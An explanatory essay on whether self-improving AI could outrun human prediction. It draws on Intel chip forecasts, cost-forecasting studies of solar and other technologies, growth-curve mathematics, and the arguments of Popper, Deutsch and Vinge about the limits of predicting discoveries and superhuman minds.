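# Could self-improving AI outrun human prediction?

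## What it means to say AI could outrun prediction

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Many writers since then have expected it to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating and takes AI far beyond human ability. People often add that once this starts, nobody will be able to predict technology any more. As usually stated, this claim combines several different complaints about forecasting, one of which would be true even if AI had never existed.

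A case from the chip industry shows the difference. In *Microprocessors circa 2000* (October 1989), four Intel engineers, Gelsinger, Gargini and colleagues, forecast that a microprocessor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors on a piece of silicon about an inch square. Intel's newest chip at the time had 1.18 million. The Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million, according to the list of Intel chips in *Moore's Law*. The engineers overshot by 19% over eleven years in which the transistor count grew 36-fold.

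People would use 42 million transistors to search the web, among other things, but in October 1989 there was no web. Archie, usually counted as the first internet search engine, came out in September 1990 and searched only lists of file names. WebCrawler, the first to search the full text of web pages, followed in 1994. Nobody could have predicted either of them from a transistor count. One of the four engineers, Yu (1996), conceded the general point in *The Future of Microprocessors*: "no one predicted the first spreadsheet." Yu added that before the first PC there was no framework in which anyone could have thought of it. Intel also underestimated demand for its own product. While designing the Pentium, the company expected to sell about three million in 1995, and the real figure was close to 60 million.

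Call the search-engine problem trivial unpredictability: nobody can list the content of future inventions in advance. This held in 1989 and in 1889, and it holds at any rate of progress, fast or slow. It is trivial only in the sense that it comes free with the idea of an invention. (It was not trivial to anyone who sold paper ledgers.)

Substantive unpredictability is stronger. It means that forecasts of a stated quantity, at a fixed lead time, become much worse than they used to be because progress in AI drives further progress. The lead time has to stay fixed because any forecast gets worse when it reaches further ahead. The cause matters too. If a war cut off the supply of chips and ruined forecasts of computing power, that would not be evidence about self-improving AI. Both names are working labels, not established terms.

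The weaker claim does not support the stronger one. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that predictions about technology are notoriously unreliable, but still calls it "misguided" to do away with prediction altogether. He was answering two authors who had called predictability irrelevant to preparing for nanotechnology. The Intel engineers, for example, had no idea what their chips were for, but their transistor forecast was good enough to plan a factory around.

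### Content, error and speed

"AI will outrun prediction" can mean that we cannot predict what AI systems will invent. This is trivial unpredictability again, though perhaps more extreme, since a mind far better than ours might invent things we could not understand even after seeing them.

It can also mean that errors in forecasts of rates and dates become very large. Forecasters know which quantity they are predicting, such as the length of task an AI can finish or the year some threshold is crossed, but their forecasts are off by a factor of ten where they used to be off by a factor of two. If runaway feedback causes the larger errors, this is substantive unpredictability.

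Or it can mean that change comes faster than people can revise their forecasts and respond. This can happen even when the forecasts are perfect. Suppose a capability doubles every month, as forecast, and the committee responsible for it meets once a year. The capability grows about 4,000-fold between meetings, so the committee can't respond in time even though the forecast was right. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* also separates prediction from response when it argues that we may be unable to say what superintelligent beings will think of, but can still reasonably expect profound changes and need to start preparing now.

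People routinely offer evidence for one of these meanings as evidence for another. An unforeseen invention is no evidence about error bars, and a year of fast progress is little evidence about them unless somebody wrote down a forecast beforehand.

### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs a quantity, a lead time and an error band so that it can be shown to be wrong. "AI will be much better soon" has none of these, so it isn't a forecast.

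It is hard to specify exactly what quantity a forecast predicts, and a forecaster who can choose afterwards can make the forecast look more accurate. The Intel forecast was 19% too high if the test is the Pentium 4. But according to Slater (1999), the largest microprocessors already had more than 100 million transistors by the end of 1999, and the forecast was less than half that number. The forecast of processing speed is even less clear. The 1989 article projected more than 2,000 million instructions per second for a chip with several processors working together, while Yu's later table of the same predictions lists 700 million, presumably for a single processor.

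The error band matters just as much. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and warned that a single-number forecast has limited value unless it is very accurate, and can be dangerous if people take it too seriously. Their own forecast for solar panels is better because it gives a quantity, a date and a chance of being wrong. It put the probability that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level at about 5%.

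The forecast horizon is the longest lead time at which forecasts of a quantity stay within a stated error. The term comes from work on natural systems. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* defines it as the time at which average forecast quality drops below a chosen threshold, and traces the idea back at least to Edward Lorenz's work on weather.

Whether solar prices count as predictable over a given period depends on how much error is allowed. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the error has two sources. Each year brings a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster also estimates the trend from past data and gets it slightly wrong, which adds more error with every further year. Together these make the squared error grow roughly as τ + τ²/m, where τ is the lead time in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.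 For solar panels they had 33 years of data, a price falling about 10% a year and yearly noise of about 15%. With those figures, their full formula gives a forecast horizon of about three years if the price must land within a factor of two of the forecast with roughly 95% confidence. If a factor of four is enough, the horizon is a little over nine years.

Weather forecasters have extended their prediction horizon over the past decades with faster computers and better methods. People disagree about how far a horizon can be extended. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes at length the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who holds that past a certain time frame uncertainty dominates and more computing power doesn't help. Substantive unpredictability means that the horizon shrinks because progress feeds on itself.

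How far ahead people can predict also depends on the quantity, even within one industry. The 1989 team predicted that a chip in 2000 would run at 250 MHz, but the Pentium 4 ran nearly six times faster. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) admitted that Intel had clearly underestimated the gains in speed, and then forecast a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. Chips did reach a billion transistors, but clock speeds stalled at around 3 or 4 GHz, largely because faster chips ran too hot, a danger that Gelsinger's paper had described in detail. Intel used the same method for both quantities and predicted transistor counts well twice, but its clock speed forecasts were far too low the first time and far too high the second.

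Transistor counts were easier to forecast than most things because thousands of engineers were paid to make the forecast come true. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, describes technologists under pressure to deliver the breakthroughs that would keep the industry in line with it.

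### Kinds of growth

Arguments about self-improving AI depend on the shape of a growth curve, which is easiest to see from how long each doubling takes.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time never changes. The computer scientist Jim Gray pointed out in *What Next?* that if computing doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will add as much processing power as all earlier processors combined. Even for growth this fast, a forecaster needs to know only the percentage, because it stays the same.

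In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Gray's figures for computing fit this pattern over the long run. Performance for a given price doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, in the age before transistors, and every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985.

Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, a super-exponential curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. For example, if the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four.

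| Years taken by each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Super-exponential, never infinite | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | just under 4 |

In the middle row, each doubling takes less time than the last (the tenth takes a fifth of a year), but the times shrink slowly enough that their sum has no limit, so the curve stays finite at every date. *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* gives a curve of this type for the world's wealth, an exponent of an exponent, in which the doubling time halves at regular intervals. Which row a feedback loop in AI research would follow depends on how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. A growth equation expresses that strength as a single exponent.

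The two accelerating rows are identical for the first three years, so a forecaster with perfect data up to that point could not tell them apart. By year four, one curve has doubled fewer than four times, while the other has gone to infinity.

When growth is faster than exponential, its doubling time keeps shrinking, so any measured doubling time becomes outdated. On a simple hyperbolic curve, the doubling time is always half of the time left before the singularity, so it falls by 50 years every century. One such curve in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) has a doubling time of 540 years at the year 1000, and a projection that kept that doubling time would soon fall far below the curve. The paper calls such projections "meaningless and misleading" for any growth that isn't exponential.

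Writers use "super-exponential" in different ways. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) applies the term to any AI capability curve with a positive third derivative, meaning that its acceleration is increasing. An ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative at every point, so this definition cannot separate the first row of the table from the other two. Orban concedes that shrinking doubling times require more than a positive third derivative. The paper tests its detection method only on simulated data, so it offers no evidence about which kind of growth AI is following.

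### Fast is not the same as unpredictable

Progress can accelerate and still be predictable. Growth in the hyperbolic row speeds up without limit, but anyone who knows the rule behind it can calculate the date of the twentieth doubling to the second.

Coal is the opposite case, because its price is hard to predict even though it is neither accelerating nor improving. Farmer and Lafond report that the price, adjusted for inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. They could not statistically rule out a random walk, in which each year's price is the previous year's plus a random step. A forecaster can offer little more than today's price and a wide range around it.

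In real data, though, technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger forecast errors. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the faster ones were also noisier, and a straight line through the points accounted for 87% of the variation in noise. Milk in the US got about 2% cheaper a year, with yearly noise of about 2%. DNA sequencing fell in price by more than half each year, and its noise was about forty times that of milk. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance. They suggest that fast-moving fields may accept more risk for higher returns, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. Transistor prices were a partial exception, only about 60% as noisy as the line would predict for their rate of improvement, which may be part of why Moore's law gave people such confidence in forecasting.

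This is a real but limited reason to expect forecasts to get worse if AI progress speeds up. The comparison is between 53 technologies that each improved at a roughly steady rate. It doesn't track how forecasts change when a single technology accelerates, and none of the technologies was improving itself.

Acceleration can also hurt forecasting in a simpler way. Suppose forecasters can predict about five doublings ahead before their errors grow too large. If the doubling time falls from two years to two months, their horizon shrinks from ten years to ten months, even though they can still predict five doublings ahead. This matters because governments and companies plan in years.

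### Three schools of singularity

Much of this argument has used the word "singularity", which has had too many meanings. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine of the word's meanings. One is "prediction horizon", the idea that the future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge. Another is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg complains that critics treat every version as if it were that one and dismiss them all as physically impossible.

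Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, divides singularity claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and an ambitious strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

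The event horizon school is associated with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the world afterwards will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that people would have to be at least as smart as a smarter-than-human mind to predict what it would do, so the future after such a mind exists is absolutely unpredictable.

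The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which descends from Good and includes Yudkowsky, is that intelligence produces technology that can raise intelligence, which then produces better technology. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and AI reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

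Yudkowsky argues that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Kurzweil's school says it can forecast when things will happen, which Vinge's school considers impossible. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. On Vinge's view, that person is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. On the intelligence explosion view, the curve itself is wrong, because progress would speed up once faster minds were doing the research.

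Vinge's claim conflicts with forecasts of what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, but not with extending a curve to estimate when it will arrive, since humans are still doing the work until then. So a person can consistently believe that the arrival date is predictable and the aftermath isn't, and many people do.

Others had separated these ideas earlier. Sandberg credits the grouping to Bostrom, who took part in a 1998 online debate run by the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Bostrom distinguished very rapid progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and doubted that the third would hold even if the first two did. Writers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, still use this division, but everyday use of the word "singularity" remains loose. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,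 announced that "we are now in the singularity" and described it as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. Taken literally, his description matches the accelerating change school's view, in which progress follows a curve that forecasters can extrapolate.

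## Popper's argument, and the technology trends that were forecast anyway

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument behind trivial unpredictability in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His main target was Marxism. He used "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws that a scientist could use to work out where society is heading. (The word usually means something else, as Mises Wire points out.) Popper's argument is good, but it rules out less than people tend to think. Since 1957, forecasters have tested their methods on dozens of technologies whose invention nobody foresaw, and many of the forecasts were usable.

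### Why nobody can predict a discovery

Popper's first premise is that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. He says even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions must accept this. His second is that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, so historicism fails because no theory of history can make predictions the way theoretical physics does.

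Few people would dispute the first premise after a century that produced antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the transistor. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper supports with logic alone. He writes that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If a physicist could work out today the theory she will discover next year, she would have the theory today, so it wouldn't be next year's discovery.

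Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results, because the answer arrives too late to count as a prediction. He said the same of groups of predictors working together. If Popper is right, a superhuman AI could not predict its own discoveries either.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

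The story works because the wheel is a new concept, so anyone who can state the prediction already has the invention. It works less well for things people can describe long before they can build them. Writers imagined flying machines for centuries before the Wright brothers flew one, but nobody could state the working design in advance.

MacIntyre wanted to challenge social scientists' and managers' claims to expert knowledge, but he did not think everything was unpredictable. According to *Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary, he lists three sources of unpredictability besides new concepts: people cannot predict their own future actions, social life is like several games going on at once, and some things happen by pure chance. He also lists what stays predictable: people keep to schedules, nature is regular, social position affects a person's opportunities,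 and statistical regularities can hold even when nobody can explain them. A steady fall in the price of a technology is one such statistical regularity.

### What the argument leaves open

"The growth of knowledge" can mean what people will learn, or how much they will learn and how quickly. Popper's proof covers only what they will learn. Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it. But a forecaster can predict that solar panels will cost 10% less next year without knowing which improvements will lower the cost, or anything about silicon.

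Totals are often easier to predict than the events that make them up. Turchin's *human unpredictability is overrated* uses suicide as an example. A single suicide is quite unpredictable, but the number in the United States in 2026 can be predicted to within a small margin. The price of a technology can be predictable in the same way when it depends on hundreds of small improvements to materials, machines and factories, because if one fails, another may make up for it.

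This averaging stops working when a single discovery decides the outcome. A chart of explosive power per kilogram drawn in 1935 would have given no indication of the atomic bombs of 1945. Forecasters who don't know what such a discovery will be can't predict the rate of progress either. So whether Popper's argument applies to rates depends on how much of a field's progress comes from a few large discoveries, which is an empirical question.

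Popper's argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. He wrote that it was compatible with testing economic theories by predicting that certain developments would take place under certain conditions. Some defenders of Marx also rely on this exception for conditional predictions, and reply that Marx described tendencies instead of making unconditional predictions.

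Popper's argument holds at any rate of progress, so someone who expects an AI takeoff can't cite it as evidence that one will come.

### Deutsch's stronger claim

The physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's argument by separating prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. According to a Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, prophecy rests on an inability to imagine future knowledge.

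A forecast about discoveries can fail even when it doesn't try to describe them. A favourite example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that scientists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws of physics, and that new discoveries were exceedingly unlikely to replace them. He had in effect forecast that the rate of fundamental discovery would be roughly zero. He was badly wrong, as relativity and quantum mechanics arrived within a few years.

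In a passage included in noah's notes, a set of personal notes on Deutsch's ideas, Deutsch says that no good explanation can predict an outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", if new knowledge will significantly affect it. This claim is much stronger than Popper's proof. It rules out forecasts like Farmer and Lafond's 5% chance that solar panels would get no cheaper by 2030, because new knowledge strongly affects the cost of solar panels.

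Deutsch could reply that a trend line is not an explanation, and that a run of successful extrapolations gives no reason to expect the next one to succeed. Popper similarly warned that a trend is not a law, and that one lasting centuries can change within a decade. Both are right that nothing guarantees that a trend will continue. But if probabilities based on trends were worthless, someone who compared thousands of them with what happened should find that they matched the outcomes poorly.

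### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for predicting inflation-adjusted unit costs. The comparison uses yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

The first formula was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The second was Wright's law, or the experience curve, which came from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of making aeroplanes. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. The usual interpretation is that people learn by doing. The third, from Goddard, makes cost depend only on annual production, so all the gains come from economies of scale rather than learning. Nordhaus's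 formula combined time with cumulative production, and one from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combined cumulative with annual production. The last was Wright's law with a one-year delay.

Nagy and colleagues compared the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data up to that year, forecast costs for later years, and checked the forecasts against the real costs. They then repeated this for other years. This is a fairer test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data. Nordhaus's formula fitted the known data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison.

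The other five formulas performed similarly. Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was worse at short lead times, which suggests that learning matters as well as scale. The Sinclair formula, and to a lesser extent Moore's law, did worse at long lead times. Performance varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

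Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly even though they attribute technological improvement to different causes. Moore's law relates cost to time alone, while Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, so that costs stop falling if production stops. Devendra Sahal suggested an explanation for the similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same curve. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years. Cost is then proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case in their data.

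A later and more detailed comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster who uses both gets less independent evidence than it seems.

### How the error grows

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line through all the past costs and read their forecasts off it. Solar costs had recently risen above the line, so the forecast awkwardly dropped straight back to it in the first year.

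Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. They work with the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a steady subtraction, and model it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of this year's cost, μ is the drift (negative for a technology that is getting cheaper), and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks have a permanent effect. If a shortage of raw material pushes the cost up this year, the forecast is for the cost to keep falling at the old rate, but from the new, higher level. The best estimate of the drift is the average of the last m yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last costs in the period.

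They gathered data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. In the main test, they based each forecast on only six years of prices. That is a poor basis for a forecast, but using such short periods let them make 6,391 forecasts, at lead times of up to 20 years. They divided each error by how noisy that technology's prices had recently been, so that they could pool results from products as different as milk and transistors.

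At a lead time of τ years, accumulated shocks and a misjudged drift together give

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With only a few years of data there is a further penalty, because the forecaster has to estimate the noise as well.

Solar panels have yearly noise of roughly 0.15 in logarithms and roughly 30 years of past changes. At a lead time of ten years, the bracket is 10 + 3.3 = 13.3. Its square root is 3.65, and multiplying by 0.15 gives an error of 0.55 in logarithms. Raising e to that power converts the error into a price factor of about 1.7. This is one standard deviation, so about two times in three the real price should fall between the forecast divided by 1.7 and the forecast multiplied by 1.7. At twenty years, the bracket is 33.3 and the factor is about 2.4.

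In the pooled data, the squared errors of real forecasts were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, and Farmer and Lafond firmly rejected that version of the model. The errors seem to be larger because shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Some of this autocorrelation may come from the data, since averaging prices over a year can create it where none existed. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for autocorrelation to the model, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. In the example, this raises the error factor to about 2.1 at ten years and 3.2 at twenty.

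| Lead time | Expected fall in price | Error factor, simple formula | Error factor with autocorrelation | Chance that the price has risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 5 years | 39% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 10 years | 63% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 9% |
| 20 years | 86% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4% |

The table uses the solar trend, a drift of −0.10 a year, and the last column allows for autocorrelation. As the lead time gets longer, the forecast price becomes less accurate, but the forecaster can be more confident that the price will have fallen. Over a single year the noise is larger than the trend, so a rise would not be very surprising, but over twenty years the accumulated fall is larger than the noise. The table shows no date at which prediction suddenly stops working.

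With the added number, the spread of the real errors matched the predicted spread closely enough to pass the team's statistical test. This is a problem for Deutsch's argument, because the forecasts gave probabilities for costs that new knowledge strongly affected. Farmer and Lafond chose the number, 0.63, to fit these same errors, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on fresh data would be. Still, a single number had to work for 53 technologies and twenty lead times at once, and it might easily have failed. At lead times beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of the series are long enough to test this well.

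Farmer and Lafond also found that trends were steadier than they had expected. Their forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more past data, up to the 16 years that they tested in detail. If improvement rates had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. They saw no strong evidence that errors grew faster than they would under a random walk, though they had thought this quite plausible. Errors can grow that fast when the drift itself keeps changing, as it would if AI fed back into AI research.

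Forecasters know roughly how large their errors are for ordinary technologies, and those errors provide a baseline for substantive unpredictability. Anyone who claims that AI has made forecasting break down needs to show clearly larger errors.

### Solar power

Solar panels are the best-known success of this kind of forecasting. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330. Throughout those decades, many experts expected the decline to slow.

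Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large energy models, which governments and the UN's climate panel use to estimate what different climate policies would cost. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and no projection reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

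Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by about 23%, and a fall of 15% a year cuts it by about 80%, so the average projection ended up too high by a factor of nearly four. Ignoring the models in 2010 and simply extending a 10% annual decline would also have given too high a figure, but only by a factor of about 1.9. If the costs of installed systems are about as noisy as those of panels alone, that error is within the normal ten-year range in the table above.

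It is a little unfair to judge these outputs as forecasts, since the modellers call them projections, but people used them to plan. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023) suggests that the modellers went wrong because they relied on outdated data, left out learning curves, capped how fast solar power could spread, and set a minimum for its cost. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below such minimums, and they knew of no evidence for assuming any minimum.

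There were social reasons too. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz for *is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in price in ten years, even though the price of solar power fell that much in the 2010s.

Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), using a version of Wright's law with error bars. For the first three, most of the later costs fell inside the 95% range. Electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their error bars were wide enough to reflect this. Wright's law predicts cost from the number of units produced, and the team used the real production figures from after the forecast date. The hindcasts therefore tested whether costs can be predicted when production is already known, whereas a forecaster in 2010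 would have had to predict production too.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Jing Meng and three colleagues (2021), offers a fairer comparison between people and formulas. For six energy technologies, it sets experts' past forecasts against what Moore's and Wright's laws would have predicted from the same dates. The formulas' ranges contained the real 2019 costs much more often, and their central forecasts were closer. In forecasts for 2030, the experts tended to give narrower ranges than the formulas, which is a bad sign given that their earlier ranges had missed more often.

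But the formulas were not very accurate either. Every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and market forces were changing the whole energy sector at once. Anadon, one of the four, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they had studied one period and a group of related technologies. If the six forecasts all missed in the same direction for the same reason, they should count as closer to one failure than to six independent ones.

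Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the US were too low by a factor of about three. Past prices would have been a better guide than people's hopes for nuclear power or their doubts about solar power.

*Clean technology cost projections* (October 2025) notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, years after researchers pointed out the pattern.

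### Where the trends fail

A formula that extrapolates from past data cannot predict a change in the trend. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in their data, but concluded that these were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts overall. Their conclusion applies to the average of 53 technologies, so a forecast for any one of them could still fail.

The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell steadily until laboratories began switching to a new generation of machines around 2008, and then it fell far faster. A forecaster in 2006 could have extended the curve perfectly and still been wrong by a large factor within a few years. Solar power prices broke from their trend in the other direction, though by less, when they rose in early 2021 after the cost of polysilicon jumped.

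The choice of technologies also makes the results look better. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had shown no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They could do this because they had the whole record, but a forecaster early in a technology's history has to guess whether it will turn out like transistors or like nuclear power. Bill Gates once said that exponential improvement is rare and that computing had spoiled everyone. Nagy and colleagues disagreed because they found exponential improvement throughout their data, though it was slower than in computing. But Way and colleagues put the vast majority of technologies in a group whose costs have stayed roughly flat after inflation, which suggests that Gates was mostly right about technologies in general.

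The data also leave out some difficult years. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of their price records come from a book published in 1972. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, when plastics prices would have been hard to forecast.

Forecasts also go wrong when a technology reaches the end of its growth. Successful products tend to spread along an S-curve, growing exponentially for a long time and then leveling off as the market fills up. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more slowly too. Forecasters can't easily tell from the early part of an S-curve when growth will slow. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and develops a method that also uses regularities in how earlier technologies spread.

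Technologies with no price history are even harder to forecast, because the formula needs past price changes. Even a shorter record makes forecasts less accurate. In the worked example, cutting the record from 30 yearly changes to five raises the ten-year error factor from 1.7 to about 3.2, once the factor includes uncertainty about the noise.

Forecasters can say something about a new technology's costs even before there are past prices to extrapolate from. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (August 2026), experts are poor at guessing these future costs, but they can reliably judge how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Sievert and colleagues (2024) used such judgements to place technologies among older ones with known rates of improvement. When they tried this on onshore wind, solar panels and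 concentrated solar power, their cost ranges overlapped with the real costs by 83% to 100%, though wide ranges can achieve high overlap easily.

None of these methods helps identify the next important invention. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) found that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of choosing breakthrough technologies, and suggested that people might do better by watching for rapid, steady improvement in components such as computer chips. Choosing breakthroughs means predicting what people will discover, and Popper's argument applies in full to that kind of prediction.

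The steadiness of these trends can also mislead, because a smooth curve of results doesn't show the effort behind them. Chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going. If the supply of research effort suddenly changed, the trend might change too.

Moore's and Wright's laws give different forecasts if production growth speeds up. Suppose that the cost of something falls about 10% a year while cumulative production doubles every three years. Under Wright's law, each doubling then cuts the cost by about 26%. If cumulative production starts doubling every year and a half, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall about 18% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. After ten years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 2.7. Nagy and colleagues discuss a sudden jump of this kind in solar production, but they could not tell from their data which law would hold,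 because they had too few examples of technologies whose production had departed from steady exponential growth.

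## Vinge's argument that smarter minds cannot be predicted

Popper's argument applies to every predictor, however intelligent. Vernor Vinge argued more specifically that people cannot foresee what something much smarter than they are will do. He first ran into the problem as a science fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence. The important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. In a note reprinted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, he recalls trying something similar, which the editor John Campbell rejected: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

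An author can say that a character is a genius, but must then come up with the genius's ideas. Extra time helps, since the author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, but it doesn't help with ideas the author would never have.

### What Vinge wrote in 1983 and 1993

In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. By his account in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first published the idea in a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He predicted there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that this already troubled science-fiction writers, who could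 keep a world more than a century ahead intelligible only by putting a nuclear war in between.

Vinge (1993) made the argument at greater length in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He was willing to extrapolate a trend as far as the singularity, basing its date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

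Vinge wrote that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Vinge was describing how novelists felt, and novelists need far more detail than forecasters do. They have to invent characters, conversations and machines that do particular things, while a forecast of energy use in 2060 needs only one number and an error band.

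Vinge's 1983 column compares the singularity to the centre of a black hole. His 1993 paper is often credited with comparing it to the event horizon, but that paper mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. Physicists can calculate what happens to an object that crosses the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape, but their equations break down at the centre, which is the singularity. Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, complains that later descriptions are inconsistent about which of the two is meant. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he chose the word "singularity" for a place where the rules change profoundly, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

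Vinge varied in how strongly he stated his claim. In *Singular Visionary*, Kevin Kelly's interview with him for Wired, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his 2005 talk, he claimed only that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called later events as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

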